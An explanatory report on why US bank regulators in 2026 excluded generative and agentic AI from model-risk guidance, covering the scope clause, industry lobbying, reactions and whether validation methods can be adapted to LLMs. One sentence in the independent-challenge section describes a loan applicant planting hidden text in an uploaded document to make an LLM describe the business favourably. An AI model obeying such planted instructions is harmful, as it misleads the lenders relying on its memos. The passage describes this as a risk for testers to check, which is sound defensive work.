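# Why regulators exclude frontier AI from existing risk frameworks, and the consequences

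## What a risk framework covers and how new technology is left out

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators in the United States replaced their guidance on model risk, the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers statistical models and older forms of artificial intelligence, but not the newest forms, generative and agentic AI. The agencies wrote in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The OCC put the same wording in the main text of its bulletin to bank chief executives,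 *Model Risk Management* (2026).

As a result, supervisors have described how a bank should test and monitor a statistical model that sets credit limits, but not a chatbot that does part of the same job. An OCC report of December 2025 found that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and that some already used sophisticated models for credit underwriting, fraud detection and customer service, according to a summary in regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The summary does not separate generative tools from older machine learning, so it doesn't show how much bank AI the exclusion affects. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the bank agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Regulators of medicines,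 medical devices and consumer products have also had to decide whether to fit new AI into old rules.

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps and acts through tools, such as a payment system or a web browser, with limited human direction. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model can fall well behind within a year.

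The classes that regulators exclude are much wider than frontier AI. A small LLM that runs on a laptop and tidies up emails is generative, so the bank agencies excluded it along with the strongest models of 2026. Capability also doesn't track danger very closely. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners whose title is the US government's new official term for AI of every kind. It says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The April guidance might exclude such an agent both because it is an agent and because the agencies' definition of a "model" leaves out deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

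### What a risk framework contains

A risk framework is a set of rules or official guidance on how organisations must or should identify, test, control and monitor a kind of risk. The 2026 guidance is typical. When a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, for example, the developers first state clearly what the model is for. They test it on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it, and on data from other periods. People with some independence from the developers then validate the model, usually before it is first used, by checking that its design is sound and that it performs as intended. If an urgent business need requires the bank to use the model sooner, it can limit that use or monitor the model more closely until validation is complete.

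Once the model is running, the bank compares its predictions with actual defaults and looks for changes in customers or markets that might make it unreliable. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, documents them and names the people responsible. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who have the knowledge to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor doesn't share the code and data. How thoroughly a bank does all this varies with how much money depends on the model and what decisions it supports.

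A scope clause is the part of a rule or guidance document that sets out what it applies to and what it does not. The rest of the document, including any advice on validation, does not apply to a system outside that scope. The agencies limited the scope of the 2026 guidance by bank size, type of model and named technology. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also find it relevant. It covers only complex quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It also excludes generative and agentic AI by name. Unlike the size threshold, this exclusion is not flexible, so even a very consequential LLM at a very large bank is outside the guidance.

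### Rules, guidance and technical standards

How much an exclusion matters depends partly on the legal force of the document that contains it. Unlike regulations, supervisory guidance isn't legally binding. A regulator uses it to explain how it means to exercise its discretion and which practices it generally considers sound. Five agencies issued a statement drawing this distinction in 2018. Groups representing financial institutions then petitioned for a rule, because they wanted the statement to bind future agency leaders, and the OCC issued its final rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*, in 2021. Under the rule, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the OCC may not bring an enforcement action on that ground. Examiners may still point to guidance for examples of safe conduct.

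The agencies repeated the principle in the 2026 guidance, which they say sets no enforceable standards. This makes the exclusion less significant than it first appears. An examiner could not have faulted a bank merely for ignoring the guidance on its credit models, so the makers and users of generative tools were not excused from a duty that others must meet. They did lose a shared account of good practice, which is still useful because, as the OCC noted in 2021, banks sometimes ask for guidance and it helps examiners treat different banks consistently.

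Technical standards are detailed specifications that companies can often choose whether to follow. Under European product law, following some standards, called harmonised standards, gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the use of this presumption in the EU's AI Act to older product-safety rules. The presumption applies only once a reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal of the European Union. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expected the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to publish the first harmonised standards for the Act in 2026. If a harmonised standard leaves out a technology, the makers of that technology must still meet the legal requirements, but they have to prove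 their compliance another way.

### Exclusion and silence

An exclusion is a deliberate decision, stated in a rule or its drafting, that a framework does not apply to a technology. Many old rules, by contrast, don't mention generative AI because their drafters had never seen it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the earlier US guidance on model risk, from April 2011, predated generative AI, whereas its replacement explicitly excludes it.

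General wording in an old document can cover an unforeseen invention, so until April 2026 a bank or an examiner could at least ask whether the 2011 wording covered a particular chatbot. The exclusion in the 2026 guidance rules out that reading. An exclusion also tends to come with a reason that outsiders can examine.

Commentators sometimes confuse regulatory silence with express exclusion. An opinion article in American Banker is titled *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, although the text it discusses expressly excludes generative AI. The article attributes the exclusion to the technology changing too quickly for any fixed framework to keep up. That is a plausible reading of "novel and rapidly evolving", but the agencies don't say why rapid change justifies the exclusion. It might make the established tests invalid for these systems, or it might only mean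 that new, detailed advice would soon go out of date. The second is a weaker reason for excluding the systems from broad principles that already existed.

### Four kinds of exclusion

Exclusions also differ in what the regulator does with the technology after leaving it out. There are four main kinds, and some cases combine them:

- The regulator leaves the technology to the organisation's own judgement. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies advise banks to let their own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for tools outside its scope.
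- The regulator excludes the technology and also bars it from important uses. In the draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed supplement to the quality rules for making medicines, the drafters leave out generative AI and LLMs and add that such models "should not be used" in critical applications.
- The technology falls outside because of the maker's stated purpose. US medical device law turns on a product's intended use, so a chatbot that its maker offers for general conversation can be outside the law even if people ask it about their symptoms.
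- Lawmakers move the technology to separate rules. The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models, in Articles 53 and 55, and another for AI systems in high-risk uses, in Articles 8 to 15, as Danish Standards (2025) set out in a presentation on the Act.

These arrangements give the decision about safety to different parties. A bank that relies on its own judgement may test as much as the guidance would have suggested, or more, but outsiders have no common standard for checking. The draft rule for medicines, by contrast, is stricter than the framework for critical production steps, because a manufacturer could not qualify an LLM for such a step even by testing it well. The rule is still a draft, and the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on it in mid-2026 after a consultation in which, according to the agency, responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative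 AI. Where the law depends on a product's stated purpose, the maker has considerable control over whether the product is covered, and the maker's description may count for more than what customers do with the product.

Separate rules can be more or less comprehensive than the ones they replace, and there may be a gap before they take effect. They may also use different categories. According to Danish Standards, the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply early in the supply chain, while its duties for high-risk uses apply late in the chain and to all types of AI. Both sets of duties could therefore be relevant to a high-risk product built on a general-purpose model.

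### Which duties survive

Technology left out of a risk framework is usually still regulated, because general legal duties still apply. For example, a bank must follow lending law even when it uses a chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports the OCC's position that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. The OCC also tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, since it adds to operational, compliance and credit risks that banks must already control. A regulator can act without first issuing guidance on a technology. The OCC's 2021 rule states that the agency's powers come from statutes and regulations, and that it does not have to issue guidance before using them.

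But general duties are only a partial substitute. A law against unfair treatment of borrowers requires a result but leaves the bank to work out how many test cases to run on an LLM or how often to repeat them. Supervisors may also enforce the remaining duties less readily than before. The petitioners behind the 2021 rule had asked the agencies to limit formal criticism to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies declined, saying examiners should catch poor practices before they become that serious.

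In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC moved much of the way towards the petitioners' position. According to an OCC (2026) bulletin, their joint rule lets examiners issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism, only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or for a practice that departs from prudent standards and threatens serious harm. The practice must have materially harmed the bank's finances, be reasonably expected to do so, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners may make an observation about lesser weaknesses, but they may not require an action plan or track whether the bank responded. A poorly tested chatbot would presumably count as a lesser weakness if it involved no violation of these laws and threatened no material loss.

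### How to judge an exclusion

To judge whether excluding a technology was sensible, one has to check each step of the existing framework against it, because some steps may apply even if others do not. A bank can record an LLM in an inventory and write down its purpose as easily as it can for a credit model. Other requirements are harder to meet. The draft annex for medicines covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and many generative systems do not. If most of the steps apply, novelty is a poor reason for excluding the technology from all of them.

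The exclusion left uncovered whatever the old framework would have added to the duties that still apply, which can be far less than the whole framework. Any immediate harm also depends on what organisations were using at the time, since a gap in the rules for a tool that nobody has deployed causes none.

The last question is who filled the gap. The same regulator may issue something new. The bank agencies announced plans in April 2026 to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and the OCC followed with a framework for examiners in November. Legislators, courts, insurers or the organisations themselves may also step in. These substitutes vary in force as much as the original documents do, and a new document on the excluded technology does not always provide what the old one would have. Morrison Foerster reads the OCC's framework as giving examiners points to consider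 without setting supervisory expectations for the banks.

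## The 2026 exclusion of generative AI from US bank model-risk guidance

### How the 2011 guidance arose

The OCC advised its examiners on credit-scoring models in 1997 and published guidance on validating models of all kinds in 2000. In April 2011 it joined the Federal Reserve in issuing broader guidance, which bankers usually call by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. This guidance covered how banks develop, use and oversee their models, as well as how they validate them.

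In the introduction, the Federal Reserve and the OCC pointed to banks' growing reliance on models, which they attributed partly to new rules on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A later opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the article, banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments would fail together in a severe downturn, and too few people inside the banks had challenged those models. The two explanations are compatible, and the crisis would help explain why the agencies made independent criticism a guiding principle.

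The 2011 guidance covered every bank that either agency supervised, regardless of size, although a community bank with a few simple models could do much less than a large one. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017 but did not expect banks with less than $1 billion in assets to apply it unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

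The definition of a "model" was broad, covering any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be an expert's opinions, as long as the output was "quantitative in nature". In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the OCC added that more qualitative approaches were outside the guidance but "should also be subject to a rigorous control process".

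The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act (*Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, 2019). This 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had never sent the guidance. GAO accepted that the guidance was non-binding but held that Congress was still entitled to review it. This finding is narrower than American Banker's interpretation that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label".

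### How the guidance came to cover AI

The agencies never amended the 2011 guidance to mention AI. In August 2021, the OCC wrote in its Model Risk Management booklet for examiners that AI tools may fall within the guidance, according to *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform to Promote Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2025), a letter to the White House from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

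GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) found that federal financial regulators were overseeing AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations. GAO considered model-risk guidance useful for this, but criticised the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) because its guidance was too narrow and not detailed enough to help credit unions manage AI. GAO recommended that the guidance cover a broader variety of models, and the NCUA generally agreed. In April 2026, the three bank agencies narrowed their own model-risk guidance.

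Banks disagreed about whether the 2011 guidance applied to generative tools. The article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* in the trade publication Risk.net reported that most banks classed Microsoft's Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, not models, and so gave them to employees without validating them. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated generative models by default. Risk.net does not give the number of banks that did not, so it is hard to say how unusual these two were.

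### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The new definition of a "model" is narrower. A method must now be "complex" to qualify, and the agencies removed "mathematical" from the list of theories it might apply, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies also dropped the sentence that had explicitly included methods with qualitative inputs. Sullivan & Cromwell read the new definition as an attempt to cover fewer systems and to reassure banks that had been unsure about some of their tools.

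The $30 billion threshold appears to come from the OCC's internal organisation, since the OCC supervises banks below that size as community banks. The agencies now give much less detail for the models that remain covered. Sullivan & Cromwell note that under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year, and boards or their delegates were to review model-risk policies annually. The agencies have dropped both instructions. If they had kept generative AI within scope, banks would therefore have received broad principles for it, not the detailed programme of 2011.

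The sentence after the exclusion refers banks to their own "risk management and governance practices", which means governance in general. A bank may extend its model-risk procedures to an LLM or control it through its cybersecurity, purchasing or compliance departments. Some readers have misunderstood this. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), for example, reports that firms must rely on "existing model risk practices" until more guidance arrives.

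The footnote containing the exclusion keeps "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" within scope. But the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic", which leaves banks to decide borderline cases. GAO had already observed that it can be hard to distinguish AI from older quantitative modelling, because statisticians used some of the same techniques for decades before anyone called them AI.

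A model covered by the guidance can also depend on a generative AI tool that is excluded. An opinion article in American Banker describes how such a tool can feed into a bank's credit models, which in turn affect the reserves the bank sets aside for expected loan losses. The guidance covers the credit models, and the Federal Reserve lists input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. Anyone validating such a credit model would therefore have good reason to ask how the excluded tool produced the data.

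The agencies withdrew several older documents on the same day. The OCC rescinded the 2011 guidance, the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the 2021 booklet for examiners and a 2021 joint statement on models that detect money laundering. The other two agencies rescinded their versions of the 2011 guidance and the joint statement. The booklet's withdrawal was significant for AI because the OCC had used it to tell examiners that AI might fall within the guidance. Orrick notes that nothing replaced the joint statement, which had addressed rapid updates to anti-money-laundering models.

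The OCC listed the exclusion of generative AI among the highlights of its bulletin, but the highlights in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) do not mention generative AI. The agencies had not asked for public comment on the text beforehand, nor had they in 2011. They promised their request for information "in the near future", without giving a date, and meant it to cover model risk in general as well as AI.

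### Whether text output would count as a model

Even without the exclusion, a chatbot might not have met the new definition of a model. An LLM internally estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, but the employee who uses it receives a summary or an email. In a footnote to its 2025 letter, the Consumer Bankers Association called it "unclear" whether generated text or images are "quantitative estimates". The 2011 wording suggests that they are not, since it required the output to be quantitative, and the agencies kept the phrase "quantitative estimates" in 2026.

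Whether an LLM counts as a model probably depends on what the bank asks it to do. If a bank gives an LLM a loan officer's notes and asks for the probability that the borrower will default, the output is a number, and a credit decision could be based on it. An LLM used this way would very likely have been a model under the 2011 guidance, which allowed wholly qualitative inputs. Under the 2026 definition, a bank could dispute whether an LLM "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories", but the system is certainly complex, and its developers trained it using statistical methods.

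The exclusion makes the most difference where an LLM produces scores, ratings or forecasts. For a chatbot that drafts emails, it mostly confirms what the definition of a model already implied. Agentic AI is similar, because making a payment is an action, not an estimate, although the agent may have relied on an estimate when deciding to pay. The agencies' footnote refers to "generative AI and agentic AI models", which might mean they thought some of these systems would otherwise qualify as models. They might also have been using "model" loosely, as most people in the field do.

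### What banks kept and what they lost

The exclusion changed very little in law, because none of the 2026 guidance is enforceable. The agencies promised not to criticise banks for non-compliance, though the FDIC said only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. All three kept their power to act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general.

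Banks had more reason to feel bound by the 2011 guidance. It was also formally non-binding, but the agencies did not say so in the text, and they tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations". Sullivan & Cromwell write that this left unclear how supervisors would treat a bank that departed from the guidance. A model-risk manager at Bank of America or Goldman Sachs who wanted to validate Copilot could therefore cite a document that examiners took seriously. After April 2026, the manager would have to rely on the bank's own policy to justify the same work, and executives can change that policy when they want to introduce a tool quickly.

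The 2026 guidance also dropped the 2011 footnote on tools that are not models, under which even a chatbot that produced only text should have had a "rigorous control process". The replacement is a weaker standard of "appropriate governance and controls", and each bank determines what is appropriate. The change may make no difference at a careful bank, but the footnote was probably the most relevant sentence in the guidance for a bank that had classed its generative tools as productivity software.

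Model-risk managers seem to have valued a common text. In April 2025, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, called for repealing the 2011 guidance. Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* that senior model-risk executives at US banks disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. These executives had a stake in the guidance, which gave their departments much of their standing. They also had to persuade colleagues to accept the checks.

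### The stated reason and the inferred ones

The only reason the agencies gave in April for the exclusion was that generative and agentic AI are novel and changing fast. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that accompanied the text, cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for revising the guidance as a whole. In a news release, the OCC (2026) connected the revision to its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden". That aim would explain why the agencies shortened the guidance, but not why they excluded generative AI while keeping other machine learning, which also creates work for banks.

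The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision gave a fuller explanation ten days later in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She told a meeting of regulators and companies that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose to apply it in unintended ways", and that new technologies like AI "may require a different approach". She said the agencies had amended the guidance to "clarify" that it does not apply to generative or agentic AI. She was speaking for herself, not her colleagues, but no other official statement from those weeks comes closer to giving a second reason.

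Her argument about overreach is separate from her argument about novelty. If the 2011 guidance was never meant for systems that write text, the agencies could have excluded them however old or stable the technology was. The 2011 definition of a model gives her some support, since it required quantitative output. It gives her less where an LLM produces a credit score, and the footnote on "rigorous control" shows that banks were expected to control tools that were not models.

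#### Complaints from the industry

Trade groups had made the same complaint in October 2025, when the White House asked which regulations were slowing the adoption of AI. The Bank Policy Institute wrote that the 2011 framework suited deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, but not generative ones. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reports the institute's claim that applying the framework to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months. The institute wanted regulators to confirm that some uses, such as productivity assistants, natural-language search and cybersecurity monitoring, need not meet model-risk requirements.

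The nine-month figure is a maximum, not a typical approval time, and it comes from a group that was arguing for change. It also seems at odds with Risk.net's report that most banks had avoided validating Copilot and similar tools altogether. Both could be true if some banks applied the guidance strictly while others found a way around it. In that case, uncertainty about which uses the guidance covered was as much a problem for the industry as the burden of complying, and regulators could have resolved that uncertainty by specifying the uses.

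The Consumer Bankers Association asked regulators to clarify that some forms of AI are not "models" and to publish advice specific to AI. It said the 2011 guidance contained "the right foundational building blocks" for managing the risks of models, including AI. But it objected to requirements that banks arrange an independent review even for low-risk models and seek information that a large AI vendor might refuse to give a smaller bank. It also complained that lenders without a bank charter did not face the same scrutiny.

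The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI for every use, which went further than the association had asked. Even the Bank Policy Institute, in its October comments, distinguished between higher-risk and lower-risk uses. According to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*, the American Bankers Association told the White House that Congress should establish a risk management framework for AI and override state requirements. The industry's complaints therefore explain why the agencies acted, but not why the exclusion was so broad.

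#### The administration's policy on AI

The exclusion also fit the Trump administration's wider policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation". PYMNTS noted that the Bank Policy Institute's proposals matched that aim. In her April speech, Bowman asked whether regulators had "successfully implemented a pro-innovation mindset", and said she expected other governance practices to support generative and agentic AI in ways that encourage innovation.

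This evidence is circumstantial. The agencies do not mention the Action Plan in the guidance or the accompanying letters. If they had only wanted to encourage adoption, they could also have kept generative AI in the guidance with little burden on banks, since they had just declared the guidance unenforceable. However, banks had treated the earlier non-binding guidance as almost obligatory, and officials may have expected them to do so again.

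#### Gathering evidence first

Some commentators think the agencies wanted to learn more before giving advice. The planned request for information supports this reading, as do the questions Bowman left open in her speech, including "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?" An industry blog post, FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), described the exclusion as a window for comment, "not a retreat". Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* argued that regulators had let banks develop their own practices before 2011 and then turned those practices into guidance, and might do the same for generative AI.

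But this explanation seems incomplete, because the agencies withdrew the old text first and promised to ask questions later. They could have asked while the 2011 guidance was still in place, or kept its footnote on "rigorous control" in the meantime. Of the inferred reasons, the complaint about overreach has the best support, because a senior official who helped shape the policy stated it publicly.

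### First reactions

The American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion on the day the agencies announced it. Its president, Rob Nichols, said the old guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" about AI and held back innovation (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026). He expected the change to help banks of all sizes, especially community banks.

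One model-risk executive told Risk.net that "everybody is in a state of mass confusion, because nobody knows what to do", in *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*. The executive was describing the replacement of the whole 2011 guidance, not just the exclusion of generative AI. The article also reports that banks welcomed the freedom to decide which models to review first, but worried about AI and future policy changes.

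The two opinion articles in American Banker agree that the old framework fitted LLMs badly. The one defending the agencies adds that not using AI is also a risk. Criminals can use AI to attack a bank without waiting for approval, it argues, so a bank that must validate its defensive tools before deploying them may be less safe. This is a good argument for letting banks use such tools before validation is complete. But the 2026 guidance already allows that for the models it covers when the business need is urgent, so the concern can be met without excluding generative AI.

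The other writer thinks the regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit but should have replaced it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and limits on acceptable performance. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. American Banker predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who is responsible for them, but will have no agreed standard for judging the answers. RealClearMarkets was harsher in May, complaining that the rulebook "no longer covers what banks actually do".

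Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made the most detailed case for reversing the exclusion, in an August submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It objected that the guidance now governs familiar statistical models but exempts the systems people understand least. It also argued that the agencies excluded generative AI because it is new, complex and evolving rapidly, all qualities that increase model risk according to the 2011 guidance.

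That last claim is only partly accurate. The agencies gave novelty and rapid change as their reason, not complexity. In 2011 they wrote that model risk increases with complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, wider use and greater potential impact, but they did not list novelty as such. A weaker version of the claim holds, because the agencies still say in the 2026 guidance that a model's risk increases with its complexity, and few models in a bank are more complex than an LLM.

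Better Markets wanted regulators to bring generative and agentic AI back within model-risk expectations and adapt those expectations to the technology. This assumes that existing methods can be adapted, which the defender in American Banker doubts, saying that full validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for tools that keep changing after a bank adopts them. Some practitioners are more optimistic. Three weeks before the exclusion, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk leader at Citi, recommended that banks formally classify generative systems as models and validate them before use. He told Risk.net that validation could not be as exhaustive as for deterministic models, and that banks would need other controls too, above all a person who checks the output.

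## Whether model-risk rules can be applied to generative AI

Some supporters of the exclusion believe that banks' methods for validating models do not work on generative AI. The AI head of a large global bank told Risk.net, in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model, such as the LLM behind Microsoft's Copilot, is a general-purpose model that a developer trains on broad data and other companies adapt to their own needs.

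The argument that model-risk rules do not fit generative AI draws on four features of the technology. An LLM can give many acceptable answers to one question, so a validator has no single right answer to check against. Employees can use it for almost anything. The vendor usually keeps the training data secret, and can change the model while the bank is using it. These features complicate different parts of validation, and some also affect ordinary models that banks have validated for years.

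### Validating a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank builds a model that uses a personal loan applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that they will default within two years.

Validators start with conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits its purpose. They read the developers' documentation and ask why the model includes each variable. They check that the estimates move in a sensible direction, such that an extra missed payment should never make an applicant look safer. They also ask whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the people who will apply. A bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the model may be unreliable for applicants like those it used to reject.

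In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's estimates with whether borrowers actually defaulted. If the model gave each of 1,000 past borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should have defaulted, and 90 defaults would be evidence that the model underestimates the risk. The bank can collect this evidence with little extra work, since it has to record who repays anyway.

Ongoing monitoring repeats the comparison after launch. The model stays the same until the bank changes it, so if its estimates get worse, the borrowers, the economy or the incoming data have probably changed.

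Independent challenge matters at every stage. If a validator objects that the developers tested a model only on years of low unemployment, the validator needs enough standing to keep the bank from using the model for large loans until the developers have tested it on a recession.

Validation does not guarantee that a credit model will work, because defaults take years to appear and the next recession may not resemble the last one. Banks validate credit models despite these limits, so it would be unfair to require validation to prove that an LLM is safe. Validation only needs to give the bank useful information about the LLM's faults.

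### Validating an LLM that drafts loan memos

Suppose the same bank buys access to a vendor's LLM to help with loans to small businesses. An analyst uploads a company's accounts, tax returns and loan application. The LLM drafts a memo on the company's finances and main risks, and a loan officer reads the memo before deciding whether to lend.

#### Conceptual soundness

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part of validation to apply to this tool. The validators cannot read the training data, and even the vendor could not fully explain why billions of numerical settings produced a particular sentence. The validators can examine the part the bank designed, such as the instructions it gives the LLM, the documents it supplies, and whether ordinary software does the arithmetic.

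*Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), by Google Cloud and the nonprofit Alliance for Innovative Regulation, recommends that regulators also give weight to tests of results and to "grounding," which means tying the LLM's output to reliable sources. For example, a bank could require every figure in a loan memo to link to the page of the accounts it came from. Google sells LLMs and would benefit from a standard that let vendors disclose less about how their models work. Still, a reviewer doesn't need the training data to see that a memo is wrong if it gives a company's debt as $400,000 and the balance sheet shows $4 million.

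Secret methods are also not new in banking. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. When it revised its model-risk rules, *Guideline E-23*, firms said they found it hard to validate products built with proprietary techniques and large external datasets. In Munipalle's covering letter to the guideline, OSFI replied that it had made no allowance for this difficulty, and that institutions should have controls to assess whether the product gives "an appropriate response". It also made no allowance for vendors that refuse to share documentation.

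OSFI's answer shifts most of the work from examining a model's design to testing its results, which gives the bank less assurance about cases it hasn't tested. With a simple credit model, a validator can work out from the formula that higher debt always raises the estimated risk, even for applicants nobody has tested. The validator has no such general assurance with an LLM, which might summarise 300 sets of accounts correctly and then misread the next one because the company reports in a foreign currency.

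#### Outcomes analysis

An LLM may write two different memos about the same company, as two good analysts would. The proposed EU annex on medicines treats such variation as a reason to keep these systems out of critical production steps. An article from the conference organiser Informa Connect argues that validators should instead stop looking for one repeatable answer and measure the spread of answers over many runs. It proposes faithfulness, groundedness, completeness and dispersion as measures.

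For the loan memo, a validator could turn these into questions that have right answers, such as whether the memo states last year's revenue correctly, whether it lists every debt in the accounts, and whether the validator can find a source for each claim. If the accounts mention a lawsuit and the validator runs the same file ten times, the lawsuit should appear in all ten memos. If two leave it out, the tool has a fault, even if the memos are well written. Differences in wording or paragraph order would not matter.

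Questions of judgement are harder because experienced loan officers may disagree about, for example, whether a memo is too optimistic about a restaurant with falling sales. The bank can have several of them rate the same memos and see how often they agree, but it can't expect the LLM to meet a standard that its own staff don't share.

The larger difference from credit scoring is that loan outcomes may not reveal a memo's errors. A default eventually exposes a bad credit estimate, but a borrower can repay despite a lawsuit that the memo left out, or default for some other reason. Someone therefore has to check the memo against the file.

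#### Ongoing monitoring

When a vendor replaces or changes the LLM, earlier test results may no longer apply. OSFI says that changes to a model's algorithms or parameters should prompt a new review, and that institutions should track version updates. Firms had asked for a grace period to install a vendor's update before validating it. Munipalle reports that OSFI refused, but lets institutions set up an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

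A bank can often ask its vendor to keep it on a fixed version, at least for a while. It can also rerun a standard set of loan files every week to catch changes the vendor has not announced. But at least one of OSFI's expectations is hard to apply to a vendor's LLM. Institutions are supposed to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. If the LLM runs on the vendor's computers, the bank has no copy to keep and can save only the old outputs.

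The bank may not deal directly with the company that makes the LLM. It might buy lending software from a firm that uses another company's model. Canadian institutions asked their regulator, OSFI, whether they had to consider this "fourth-party" model. OSFI added no special rule, but said that a review of a vendor's model should include the other models that feed into it.

#### Independent challenge

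Independent challenge needs the fewest changes, though the people who provide it may need different skills. A statistician can test a credit score, but an experienced lender is more likely to notice that a memo has skipped an awkward question. A security specialist might check whether an applicant could upload a document with hidden text telling the LLM to describe the business favourably.

The loan officer who reads each memo does not replace these people. Loan officers see one memo at a time, usually under pressure to decide, and cannot easily notice that the LLM leaves out lawsuits in a fifth of cases.

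#### Unlimited uses

Validators check a model against its purpose, which is clear for the loan-memo tool but not for Copilot. An employee might use Copilot to edit an email and then to forecast a borrower's cash flow, and no validator can test everything that thousands of employees might ask.

The bank can still decide which uses to allow, test those, and block or forbid the rest. OSFI expects institutions to record the approved uses and known limitations of every model with more than negligible risk. Limits on use are harder to enforce for an open chat window, where the bank relies on employees to follow the policy, than for a dedicated tool that accepts only loan files and produces only memos. Google Cloud argues that generative AI is not inherently high-risk and that banks should judge each use separately. That approach works well for the dedicated tool, but a bank can apply it to an open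 assistant only if it knows how employees use it.

### How many memos a validator would have to check

Much of the work of validation moves to outcomes analysis, so whether validation is practical depends largely on how many outputs people have to read.

Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of memos contain a serious error, such as a missing debt. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance that *n* randomly chosen memos would all be free of serious errors would be 0.99ⁿ. The validator needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires 299 memos with no serious errors. A statistical shortcut gives about 300, because finding no errors in *n* cases means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

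One test of 300 loan memos is manageable, but suppose employees use the LLM for 20 types of task, including summarising contracts and answering complaints. Good results on loan memos are weak evidence of good results on contracts, so the bank needs 300 error-free cases for each type, or 6,000 altogether. If the vendor updates the LLM four times a year and the bank repeats every test each time, it has to check 24,000 cases a year. At 15 minutes per case, that takes 6,000 hours, which is more than three people working full time on one product.

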